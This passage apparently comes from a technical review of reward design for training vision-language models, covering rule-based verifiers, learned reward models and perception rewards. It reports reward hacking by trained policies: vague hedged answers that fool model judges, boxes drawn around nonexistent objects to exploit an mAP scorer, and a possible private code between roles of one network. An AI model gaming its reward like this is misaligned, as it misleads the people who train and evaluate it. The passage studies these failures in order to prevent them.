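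The same team saw vague answers in pilot experiments with a carelessly designed verifier. After more than 500 iterations, a policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about a speed in a relativity problem with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some model judges gave these answers high rewards. This is reward hacking, not semantic drift, and the counting answer is also a visual shortcut. A rule that compares numbers would have rejected the counting answer.

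The run shows that training can go wrong when some verifiers are weak, and the timing of the failure fits the team's explanation. A single run cannot show how often this happens, and the team reports no repeats. Both weak verifiers were active at once, and the team reports no matching run in which only those verifiers were fixed. Yao and colleagues have since compared reward designs under more controlled conditions.

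Nor does the run show that good verifiers are enough. The GLM team reports other causes of trouble that have nothing to do with checking:

- Adding a term to the training objective to encourage variety led to garbled output and eventually to collapse.
- Excluding the least likely tokens during sampling increased the risk of garbling over time.
- Poor examples in the supervised training before the reward stage could make that stage unstable or cause it to collapse.

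The team also dropped the KL penalty, so the policy had less to hold it in place when a verifier failed.

Training each skill separately would limit the harm from a bad verifier to one skill, but it would also give up some benefits of joint training. The team trained the 9-billion-parameter model on each of four domains alone (science, text and charts, object location, and software operation) and then on all four together, using the same number of samples per domain. Joint training gave better results than any single-domain training on science, text and charts, and general questions about images, but not on object location or software operation.

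### An object-detection reward that paid for imaginary objects

A task with exact reference answers can still have a bad verifier. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to detect objects. The prompt lists several kinds of object, some of them absent from the image, and the model has to draw a labelled box around each one present.

Their first rewards were standard detection scores. One was mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the predicted boxes match the reference boxes and averages the result over the kinds of object. The official software for computing mAP skips any kind of object that does not appear in the reference for that image, so a box around a nonexistent bicycle did not lower the score. The policy learned to report everything on the list. This reward hacking weakens the link between the policy's words and the image, since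 the policy earns full reward while reporting objects that aren't there.

Shen and colleagues corrected the reward by multiplying it by a penalty for surplus boxes:

reward = min(1, number of reference boxes / number of predicted boxes) × mAP

A prompt might ask for dogs, balls and bicycles in a photograph that shows only a dog and a ball. If the policy boxes the dog and the ball perfectly but adds a false bicycle, the original reward is 1, because the software skips bicycles. The corrected reward is 2/3, because the policy drew three boxes where the reference has two.

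The correction made a large difference on both a subset of COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and OVDEval, a harder benchmark with more elaborate descriptions.

| Training | COCO subset, mAP | COCO subset, precision | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 14.2 | 56.1 | 25.5 |
| Supervised training on the same data | 18.5 | 53.2 | 26.5 |
| Reward training with plain mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
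| Reward training with the corrected reward | 21.1 | 67.3 | 31.0 |

Training with plain mAP as the reward lowered the model's mAP on the COCO test. That test scores a whole set of images together, and all 80 kinds of object occur somewhere in the set, so the software no longer skips any of them and false boxes count. Shen and colleagues also found that output grew much longer during training with an uncorrected reward, as the policy listed more and more objects. Their experiment is stronger evidence for accurate checking than the GLM run because they changed the reward while keeping the same starting model.

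The corrected reward can still fail to penalize a false box when the policy misses a real object. If the policy boxes the dog but misses the ball, it gets 0.5. If it then adds a false bicycle, it has drawn only two boxes, so the penalty factor stays at 1 and the reward is still 0.5. Shen and colleagues also warn that the penalty can make a policy too cautious and cause it to miss real objects. In their tests, however, the share of real objects found rose at all three model sizes, though by less than precision did.

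GLM's rule for locating objects may have a similar gap. It divides the number of boxes that sufficiently overlap a reference box by the total number of boxes. If the total counts the policy's own boxes, the policy can box one easy object, skip the others, and still get the full reward. If the total counts the reference boxes, drawing extra boxes doesn't lower the reward.

### What other developers do

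Other reports describe a similar arrangement. *Youtu-VL* (2026) scores object location by box overlap and document parsing by edit distance. It scores large counts by relative error, so a near miss earns partial reward. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025), on a small text-recognition model, uses rules for locating text and parsing documents, and a model judge for translation and questions. Its successor, *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), keeps this division and adds a penalty for overlong and repetitive output. *Youtu-VL* also penalizes repetition. These developers evidently did not expect correctness checks alone to prevent such problems.

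Papers disagree about what counts as accurate for a given task. For text recognition and charts, *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) rewards token-level F1, which measures how many tokens the answer and the reference share. In its usual form, F1 ignores order. If the reference is "30 in 2020, 45 in 2021" and the policy writes "45 in 2020, 30 in 2021", the tokens are the same and the reward is 1, although both statements are false. A reward based on edit distance would still be about 0.82, because only four of the 22 characters differ. A numeric check of each value against its year would give 0.

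For object location, GLM's reward depends only on whether the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes exceeds a threshold, while *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) uses a graded reward that falls with distance. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If four rollouts have overlaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, all four get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them, whereas a graded reward would still favour the best one.

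A larger disagreement is over whether to use rules or model judges. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, by the company StepFun, prefers a large language model as the verifier for general visual tasks. According to the report, the model handles different notations and imperfect reference answers better than string matching does, and it makes training significantly more stable. GLM tries a rule first in many domains and uses a judge only when the rule finds no match. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because GLM objected mainly to using a language model to find the answer in a response, whereas StepFun supports using one to compare that answer with the reference.

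Trying the rule first also does not prevent the judge's false acceptances. When a judge reviews every answer that the rule rejects, an answer passes if either accepts it. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same condition in its reward for mathematics problems. If the rule wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect answers and the judge wrongly accepted 5%, and their errors were independent, about 6% of incorrect answers would pass. The rule mainly helps by accepting correct answers that the judge would have rejected.

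StepFun also uses its verifier to penalise correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. GLM's rewards depend only on the final result, and the GLM team acknowledges that they may reinforce hallucinated reasoning when the answer is right. StepFun's verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, takes text but not images as input. If a response misread chart bars of 45 and 30 as 55 and 40, the verifier could confirm that the difference is 15, but it could not detect the misreading unless the reference answer included the bar heights.

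*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) replaces the fixed assignment of tasks to verifiers with a planning model that reads each question and chooses its checks, such as an exact match for a count or a numerical tolerance for an estimate. Developers don't have to sort every question in advance, but the planner can introduce new errors by choosing poorly.

In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for separate checkers. They trained openly documented models on 600,000 examples in six categories. After replacing parts of their method one at a time, they concluded that training on many tasks needs rewards matched to each task. This result concerns how well the models perform and is weaker evidence about whether training collapses.

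Their attempts to clean the data gave mixed results. Removing ambiguous or uncheckable questions raised the average score on spatial tasks from 56.3 to 58.2, but lowered it on science from 45.4 to 43.6. Standardising the reference answers raised the score on knowledge questions from 62.5 to 64.6 and barely changed the scores on science and charts. One might expect more consistent gains if inaccurate checking were the main obstacle, but filtering also changes which questions the model trains on, so these results don't isolate the effect of the verifiers.

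### Tasks without a checkable answer

Critics object that separate checkers cannot cover requests to vision-language models for captions, summaries and advice, because these can be good in many different ways.

When a task's answers are hard to check, one response is to train on a related task whose answers can be checked. The GLM team gives the example of video, where a description of a clip is hard to grade but a verifier can check a model's answer about when an event occurs. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a later report from the same developer, extends the idea to more than 30 task categories and adds that training on turning a single screenshot into code can help with longer coding tasks.

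This reply depends on skills carrying over from one task to another, and the evidence for that is mixed. The earlier GLM report found that a model kept its abilities quite well in domains that the reward training left out. *GLM-5V-Turbo* reports that such abilities sometimes decline, especially those least related to the training tasks. Sarch and colleagues had to include open-ended tasks to preserve their model's ability to chat about images. Related tasks therefore seem to help without fully replacing open-ended ones.

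Another reply is to divide an open-ended task into parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls many visual tasks "partially verifiable" and gives each example its own list of criteria. For a description of the rainfall chart, the list might require the value for 2021, the colour of each bar and a clear account of the change. A rule can check the value, and a model judge can assess the clarity. In the paper's audits, using rules helped reduce the number of failed responses that were wrongly accepted.

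Splitting the evaluation into criteria helps catch small errors, but only those the criteria cover. A policy that calls the blue bar green loses reward only if colour is one of the criteria. Errors in judging the criteria also accumulate. The paper's judge model marks 95% of individual criteria correctly. If its errors were independent, it would mark all ten criteria of a ten-part description correctly only about 60% of the time.

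Developers use a learned scorer with extra safeguards for tasks that rules cannot check. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes a scorer that compares each response with one from a stronger system. Separate penalties apply to mixed languages and unjustified certainty, and a response with an invented reference gets no reward. StepFun trained first on checkable tasks for 600 iterations and then on open-ended ones for 300. This order keeps a weak scorer from disrupting the first stage, but the second stage still changes the weights trained in the first.

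This last reply is hard to reconcile with the GLM team's own conclusion. If one weak verifier can endanger every skill, open-ended tasks pose the greatest danger, because a scorer's accuracy is hardest to establish there. The team lists preventing reward hacking on subjective tasks as an unsolved problem.

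## The case for reward models learned from human judgement

Ten people asked to describe the rainfall chart would write ten different descriptions, but a reader can compare any two and say which is better. Supporters of learned reward models argue that such choices are the best evidence of whether an open-ended answer conveys the right meaning to its readers. A network trained on enough of these choices can then score answers that nobody has compared.

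In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without a learned reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on questions about images, charts and reasoning, changing only the reward between runs. The first reward was a rule that gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second was the score from their learned reward model. The third gave 1 for an exact match and otherwise used the learned score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

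| Reward | MathVista (mathematics) | MME-RealWorld (perception) | LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | WildVision (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 45.2 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Exact match | 63.1 | 45.7 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| Learned score | 60.9 | 46.4 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 48.3 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

Exact matching improved mathematics but left the model worse at conversation than before training, and the learned score did the reverse. Combining them matched or beat either reward alone on all four tests. However, many of the differences are only a point or two, and there is only one result per reward. Conversation benchmarks also tend to use a model as judge, which may have the same preferences as the reward model. The experiment therefore supports adding a learned score to rules more than replacing the rules.

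### Learning a score from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a vision-language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one number, the score r. The standard way to learn from people's choices between two answers to the same question assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

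P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log P for the answer that people preferred, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss.

Suppose people prefer description A of the rainfall chart, "Rainfall rose from 30 to 45 centimetres", to description B, "Rainfall rose from 40 to 55 centimetres, a remarkable and worrying change". At first the network scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.7, which is the wrong order.

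| Score of A minus score of B | Probability assigned to the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The size of the gradient on the two scores is proportional to 1 minus the probability. That difference is 0.62 in the first row and 0.05 in the last, so training concentrates on pairs that the network ranks wrongly or with little confidence.

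The label does not record why people preferred A. They may have checked the bars, but the network can fit this pair equally well by learning that people dislike long sentences or dramatic adjectives. Only many varied pairs can rule out those explanations.

The loss also leaves the level of the scores undetermined, because adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This doesn't affect GRPO when it uses the scores directly, since it only compares rollouts within a group. But the level does matter in the combined reward. Suppose one of four rollouts matches the reference and the other three are wrong, with learned scores of 1, 0 and −1. Their rewards are 1, 0.73, 0.5 and 0.27, and their advantages are +1.38, +0.39, −0.46 and −1.31, so training would reinforce the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the reward model scored everything five points higher, that answer's advantage would rise to +0.63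 and the correct answer's would fall to +0.98.

A common way to set the overall level of a reward model's scores is to penalise pairs whose scores do not sum to roughly zero. BaseReward leaves this penalty out because accuracy on reward-model benchmarks fell as the penalty grew. Combining the learned score with exact matching also helps when no rollout matches the reference. Exact matching alone then gives the policy nothing to learn from, but the learned score still ranks the attempts.

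### Writing a critique before scoring

A single score leaves out most of what a careful reader notices about an answer, so in *MM-RLHF* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried to record more of it. They selected about 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety from a pool of 10 million, and collected answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. This produced over 120,000 ranked pairs.

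The 7-billion-parameter reward model first writes a critique of an answer, then uses the critique to score it. It learns to write critiques from the annotators' reasons, which GPT-4o expanded because the originals were terse. While learning to score, it is given these expanded critiques instead of its own, so that its early mistakes don't confuse the scoring. After training, it uses its own critiques.

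The team measured the effect of each step on 170 held-out pairs. Under the stricter measure in the last column, the model must order every pair for a question correctly.

| Scorer | Pairs correct | Questions with all pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, no critique | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from the annotators' own notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
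| Same model, given the annotators' critiques when scoring | 93% | 87% |

Critiques helped, and the last row suggests that their quality was the main limit. The sample is small, though, and in a later comparison a critique-first model did worse than a plain scorer. The BaseReward team trained several designs on the same set of about 200,000 pairs, with GPT-4o writing the critiques. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of human-preferred answers to visual questions, the critique-first model chose correctly 62.8% of the time and the plain scorer 75.6%. A poor critique can mislead the scorer that reads it. The team blames the machine-written critiques and notes that human ones are hard to collect at scale.

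Reward models can also learn to reason at length before they judge. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that this makes their scores more reliable, even when a model trained this way skips the written reasoning. Being able to skip it would matter in practice, since a training run may need millions of scores.

### More data and more kinds of task

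BaseReward is a plain scorer built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Its designers replaced the usual single-layer output with two layers, which raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5% in their trials. After training on 2.8 million pairs, BaseReward reached 82.2% on that benchmark, compared with 66.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model released in early 2025.

Wider coverage can substitute for some of this volume. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 236,000 examples of judgements on written answers about images and videos, and on images and videos generated by other models. Their model, UnifiedReward, can rank two outputs or rate one. It outputs its judgement as text, so it learns by ordinary next-token training instead of with the Bradley-Terry loss.

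The model scored 47.4% on VL-RewardBench when trained only on judgements of answers about images. More training steps on the same data raised the score to 49.0%, while training on all four kinds of judgement raised it to 66.1%. Learning to judge whether a generated picture fits its caption apparently helps a model judge whether a caption fits a picture. A newer base model of similar size raised the score further, to 77.7%.

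BaseReward's training set includes VLFeedback and RLAIF-V, two collections in which AI models, rather than people, supplied the feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a reward model trained this way learns another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. The argument that only readers can judge meaning supports using such data less strongly than it supports using human judgements.

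The MM-RLHF and UnifiedReward teams used their reward models to improve vision-language models through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of better and worse answers and scores no new rollouts. With the MM-RLHF data, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on WildVision rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. On MMHal, a test of invented visual details, the judge's average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers containing an invention stayed at 38.5%. On another test, the model invented slightly fewer objects. Because the pairs were fixed, these results are weak evidence of how a policy would behave if it had many rounds in which to exploit the scorer.

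### Giving the scorer a reference

A reward model may misread the chart just as the policy does. One remedy is to give it a trusted caption or solution along with the answer. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gave the reward model image captions and, for multiple-choice questions, the correct option. According to the BaseReward team, the reward model for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL also compares rollouts with reference answers. This makes it similar to the model judges other developers use as verifiers.

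In the last row of the MM-RLHF table, the annotators' critiques raised accuracy from 85% to 93%, which suggests how much trusted information can help. This gain overstates what a caption could do, because the critiques discussed the answers the model was scoring. They also made little difference on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 66% to 69%.

A reference, like a list of criteria, helps catch errors only in the details it covers. The reward model has to check anything else, such as the colour of a bar, against the picture.

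### Scoring without the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found that reward models often don't do this checking. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models separately on three preference datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, tested each on new pairs from the same dataset, and then removed the pictures.

| Pictures | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
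| Present in training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Removed for testing only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Removed throughout | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A model that had never seen a picture predicted which answer people, or the AI annotator, had preferred from the wording of the answers alone, and it was nearly as accurate as a model that had seen pictures.

POVID created the worse answer in each pair by inserting false details into a good one. These details were often irrelevant to the question, so a model could learn to mark down irrelevant detail without checking whether it was true. When all the answers to a question were good, the MM-RLHF annotators also added deliberate errors to create a worse one. Those edits may leave clues of their own, although people made them by hand. Length is another clue, but balancing the lengths of good and bad answers lowered the text-only models'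 accuracy only slightly.

These clues are specific to each dataset. When Li and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs from the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. In one case it was 47.8%, worse than guessing. The reward models, which also received the pictures, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the unfamiliar pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. They mostly relied on the same clues as the text-only model, even though the pictures contained the evidence they needed.

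A scorer like this cannot prevent semantic drift. "The blue bar reaches 45" and "the green bar reaches 45" look equally plausible as text, so the policy would get about the same reward for either. The language-model term in the French-to-German game had the same weakness.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that gives more weight to pairs where wording is not enough. A text-only model trains alongside the main one, and each pair receives the weight

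weight = (text-only loss) / (text-only loss + main loss)

If the main loss is 0.5 and the text-only loss is 0.05, the answer can be predicted from the text alone, and the weight is 0.09. If the text-only loss is 2, the weight is 0.8. The reward model's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell by about one point on familiar ones. The improvement is large, but the model still misjudges more than a fifth of unfamiliar pairs.

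### One action, several scores

A reward model that judges meaning should give the same score when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this with recordings of real robots in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. Each reward model is given a recording and an instruction, and rates the robot's progress from 1 to 5. They kept each recording fixed and reworded the instruction, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three language models removed rewordings that altered the meaning. In a check of 210 rewordings, the language models caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged.

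Scores are contradictory when the same recording fails (a score of 1 or 2) under one wording and passes (4 or 5) under another. When the rewording turned an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory scores on 16% of recordings, GPT-5.1 on 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61%. Recordings averaged about nine wordings each, so there were many chances for at least one contradiction. Measured per wording, GPT-5.1's verdict changed about 10% of the time.

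Two smaller models trained specifically to score robot recordings did better, at 9% and 11% of recordings. This favours learned reward models over general models that receive only a prompt. Larger size and explicit reasoning did not reliably help the general models.

If an awkward instruction lowers every rollout's score by the same amount, GRPO cancels the error. The error harms training when the wording changes which rollout scores highest. Jeung and colleagues did not train a robot on the scores, but they found that among models with similar average error, those with more contradictions picked worse recordings from a set of candidates.

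A policy that writes text, such as a captioning model, might be more affected by this weakness than the robot, because it generates the wording of its answers while the robot is given its instruction. If a reward model scores two equivalent descriptions differently, training will favour the higher-scoring wording, which over many updates could spread to pictures it fits less well. This is an inference from the robot results, which did not involve reworded answers.

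### When the policy leaves familiar ground

A reward model learns from answers written before training begins, while the policy keeps changing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the problem as compression. A single score has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and more, so very different answers can get the same score. Early in training, a high score usually means a good answer. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's data, where the score depends more on traits that are easy to produce, such as length, deference and tidy formatting.

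The drop from 91.4% to 68.1% across datasets shows how much accuracy a reward model can lose on unfamiliar answers. It is only an indirect estimate of the loss during training, because the answers in the other datasets came from different models and methods rather than from one policy at successive stages of training. Researchers could measure that loss directly by having people compare fresh rollouts at several points in a run and checking how often the reward model agreed with them.

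Image generators give some evidence of what happens under optimisation. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train the generator FLUX.1-dev with three learned rewards. They measured the results with CLIP, which scores how well an image fits its prompt, and with two automated scorers of human preference and visual appeal.

| Reward used in training | CLIP (fit to prompt) | ImageReward (preference) | Aesthetic score |
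|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.40 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 33.35 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| PickScore | 33.61 | 1.32 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 34.43 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

Training with HPSv2 and PickScore, two reward models specialised in generated images, made the images more appealing but slightly less faithful to their prompts. UnifiedReward avoided this trade-off. No people judged these images, and the three measures are learned models with their own faults, so the result is suggestive at best.

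### Do benchmark scores predict good training?

Developers usually compare reward models by how often they pick the preferred answer in a benchmark. The BaseReward paper also trained policies with two reward models, its own and R1-Reward, a model of the same size that reasons about two answers and then chooses one. This allows a small test of whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in training.

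| Test | R1-Reward | BaseReward |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF benchmark | 80.6% | 91.8% |
| VL-RewardBench | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2% | 72.8% |
| Measures on which its policy did better | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The first two benchmarks, but not the third, predicted which model would be the better reward for training. R1-Reward's lead on the third came largely from safety and from coding, where it scored 79.6% to BaseReward's 50.3%. The policies weren't trained on either skill, which may explain the mismatch. A benchmark average is a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training when it includes skills that the training doesn't use.

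Two reward models are too few to establish a correlation, and these two also scored rollouts differently. BaseReward scored each rollout once, while R1-Reward compared all 56 ordered pairs among eight rollouts, and waiting for these comparisons took up much of the training time.

Li and colleagues provide a second test. They had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question, used a reward model to choose one, and used GPT-4o to judge the chosen answers. If the reward model is useful, its chosen answers should do better than those in the first row, which involved no selection.

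| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on familiar pairs | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 43.4 | 73.3 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 49.0 | 80.5 |
| POVID | 100.0% | 46.7 | 69.6 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 39.9 | 73.1 |

The reward model with perfect accuracy made the answers on LLaVA-Bench worse. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one raised the MM-Vet score by more than five points and the other lowered it by 3.5. With Li and colleagues' reweighting method, all three reward models beat the first row on both tests. Choosing among 64 answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than hundreds of training updates, so one that fails at this selection is unlikely to be safe in reinforcement learning.

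Accuracy on familiar pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in use. This weakens some headline results. For instance, the MM-RLHF benchmark is sampled from the MM-RLHF dataset, which is also part of BaseReward's training data. The original MM-RLHF reward model scored 85% on that benchmark but about 50% on VL-RewardBench, no better than guessing.

### Ranking losses, ensembles and fresh labels

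Supporters of learned rewards have several replies to these problems. One is to keep the training objective simple. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, compared six objectives for robot reward models, with the same base model and data for each. The simplest was a triplet loss, which asks only that a later frame of a successful demonstration match the instruction better than an earlier frame does, by a set margin:

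loss = max(0, earlier frame's match − later frame's match + margin)

Once the gap exceeds the margin, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the scores apart with diminishing force. On tasks left out of training, models trained with the triplet loss ordered an average of 68.9% of frame pairs correctly, compared with 66.4% for the next best objective and 52.1% for the most elaborate one. All six objectives did poorly at tracking progress in opening a door, which takes several steps. Roy and colleagues trained no policy on these rewards, so they measured accuracy but not resistance to hacking.

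Another defence against reward hacking is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that a policy cannot fool them all at once. The BaseReward team combined models built on two different base networks. Separately, they averaged 81.0% and 78.1% accuracy across three multimodal benchmarks, and together they averaged 82.6%. Weighting the models by their performance on a validation set did no better than a plain average. In the final version, the ensemble raised accuracy on the MM-RLHF benchmark from 91.8% to 92.9%, or two more correct pairs out of 170. The team lacked the computing power to train policies with the ensemble and used a single model instead, so its results don't show whether an ensemble resists hacking.

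Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes. If one overrates confident answers and the other underrates them, the errors partly cancel. But if both have learned from the same pairs to treat irrelevant detail as a sign of a bad answer, the average repeats the mistake. The models in the BaseReward ensembles shared their training data, which includes VLFeedback and RLHF-V, two of the datasets in which Li and colleagues found text-only clues. Models trained on separately collected judgements would make a stronger ensemble.

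The most direct way to keep up with a changing policy is to collect its latest rollouts, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. The training data then includes the policy's new habits, including phrases that have begun to score well for no good reason. The reward model changes along with the policy, as the joint listeners did in the early games, but human labels help train it to reject a private code. If an AI judge supplies the new labels instead, this protection depends on whether its judgements match people's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its evaluator may develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

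Fresh rollouts may also contain few good answers. In one MM-RLHF experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model answered each question up to eight times, reward models ranked the answers, and the model trained on the rankings. It improved far less than when it trained on people's rankings of answers from stronger models. On some hard questions, all eight answers were wrong. A reward model can learn from comparing them which error is less bad, but not what a correct answer looks like. The annotators in the original project dealt with this by writing correct answers themselves when every model had failed.

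Human labels are slow to collect. In the MM-RLHF project, a question that called for a long answer took an annotator more than eight minutes on average, so 1,000 such questions would take over 130 hours. A training run can change the policy noticeably within a few hundred updates, well before people could finish labelling that many questions.

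## The case for rewarding what the model reports seeing

People cannot compare answers as fast as training produces them, but many of the errors they would catch are simple misreadings of the image. A reward for the final answer does not penalize these misreadings when the answer happens to be right, as with "55 less 40 is 15" on the rainfall chart. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attend to Evidence* that such a reward also gives the model no signal about which parts of the image justify the answer. Several groups therefore want the reward to check perception as well.

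### What long reasoning does to perception

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, studied three vision-language models trained with rewards to reason at length. They interrupted each model at commas, full stops and line breaks to make it answer immediately. Some reasoning improved accuracy on all four benchmarks, but the gains then levelled off and began to reverse. On MMStar and HallusionBench, whose answers depend heavily on the picture, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak, which cancelled almost all the benefit of reasoning.

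GPT-5 attributed 55% of the wrong answers from one of the models, Vision-R1, to misreading the image, 33% to faulty logic and the rest to faulty knowledge. In roughly 32% of all the wrong answers, Vision-R1 had misread the image but would have been right had it stopped earlier. This last figure is generous because it counts an error as avoidable if any one of many stopping points gave the right answer, which can easily happen by chance on a yes-or-no question.

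Tian and colleagues blame "visual forgetting". In an example they plot, the share of the model's attention on the visual tokens falls to almost nothing as the reasoning gets longer. This is weak evidence, since a longer text leaves a smaller share for the image in any case. In a better test, they inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, and average accuracy rose by around 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. Prompting the model to look back at the image also helped, but less.

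This resembles the drift within a single answer that Chen and colleagues measured in captions. All three models had already gone through reward training, so the experiment doesn't show whether that training made the problem worse. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*. They sorted a model's errors on WeMath, a set of math problems with diagrams, before and after GRPO with an answer-only reward. Reasoning errors fell substantially, while perception errors hardly changed.

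### Answering a second time without the image

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have the policy check its own description of the image. Training uses two passes:

1. The policy receives the image and the question. It writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer.
2. The same policy receives the question and the description, without the image, and answers again.

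The first answer earns the usual outcome reward, and the second determines the visual reward:

visual reward = 1 if the answer from the description alone is correct, otherwise 0

Both passes also earn a bonus for following the required format.

Suppose the policy describes the rainfall chart as "a grey bar at 30 for 2020 and a blue bar at 45 for 2021". The second pass can work out 15, so the visual reward is 1. If the description is "two bars showing rainfall in two years", the second pass can only guess. The reward favours descriptions that contain the information needed to answer the question. It requires no human labels or second model.

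But the check is still an outcome reward and has the same weaknesses. A description with bars at 40 and 55 also leads to 15 and earns a reward of 1. The description "the second bar is 15 centimetres taller" earns the same reward, although it contains the whole solution. The prompt calls for a description detailed enough to lead to the correct answer, which doesn't rule out including the solution. When the question reveals its own answer, even an empty description can earn the reward.

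Li and colleagues trained three models for 200 steps on about 47,000 examples from 24 public datasets, which cover mathematics, science and general questions about images. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data using only the answer reward. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before reward training | Answer reward only | With the visual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
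| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The answer reward produced most of the improvement in the two Qwen models, and the visual reward added about a point and a half. In MiMo-VL, the visual reward added more than the answer reward had. The comparison method appears to have no separate description stage, so some of the gain may come from describing the image first rather than from the reward.

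It is also unclear how the reward improves the descriptions. In the paper's equations, the visual advantage applies to the tokens of the second pass, which are the reasoning and answer that the policy writes after reading the description. The description's tokens come from the first pass and receive the advantage for the first answer. Read literally, the equations mean that the visual reward trains the policy to reason from descriptions and affects the descriptions themselves only through the shared weights. Results on MATH-500, a text-only mathematics benchmark, fit this reading. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8 with the visual reward and 68.2 without it.

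In the early games, a speaker and a listener that trained together sometimes developed a private code. In Vision-SR1, the same network plays both roles, so it could learn to write "a medium blue bar" for a height of 45 and still recover the number in the second pass. An outside reader could not recover the number from that description, so testing with one should expose the code.

Li and colleagues ran something close to this test. They gave the policy's descriptions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted how often Gemini failed to reach the correct answer even though the policy's own answer was right. They call this the language shortcut rate, because it also includes answers that the policy guessed from the text. Descriptions written in a private code should raise the rate. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 9.4% with the visual reward and 10.4% without. For the 7-billion-parameter model,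 it was 9.8% with the reward and 10.1% without, though the reward raised it on three of the seven benchmarks. The plain mean of the seven published 7B figures is 8.7% with or without the reward, so the reported averages presumably give some benchmarks more weight.

These numbers give no evidence of a private code, and little evidence that descriptions improved at 7 billion parameters. A better test would compare how often the policy and an outside model answer correctly from the same descriptions at several points during training.

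### A checklist of visual questions

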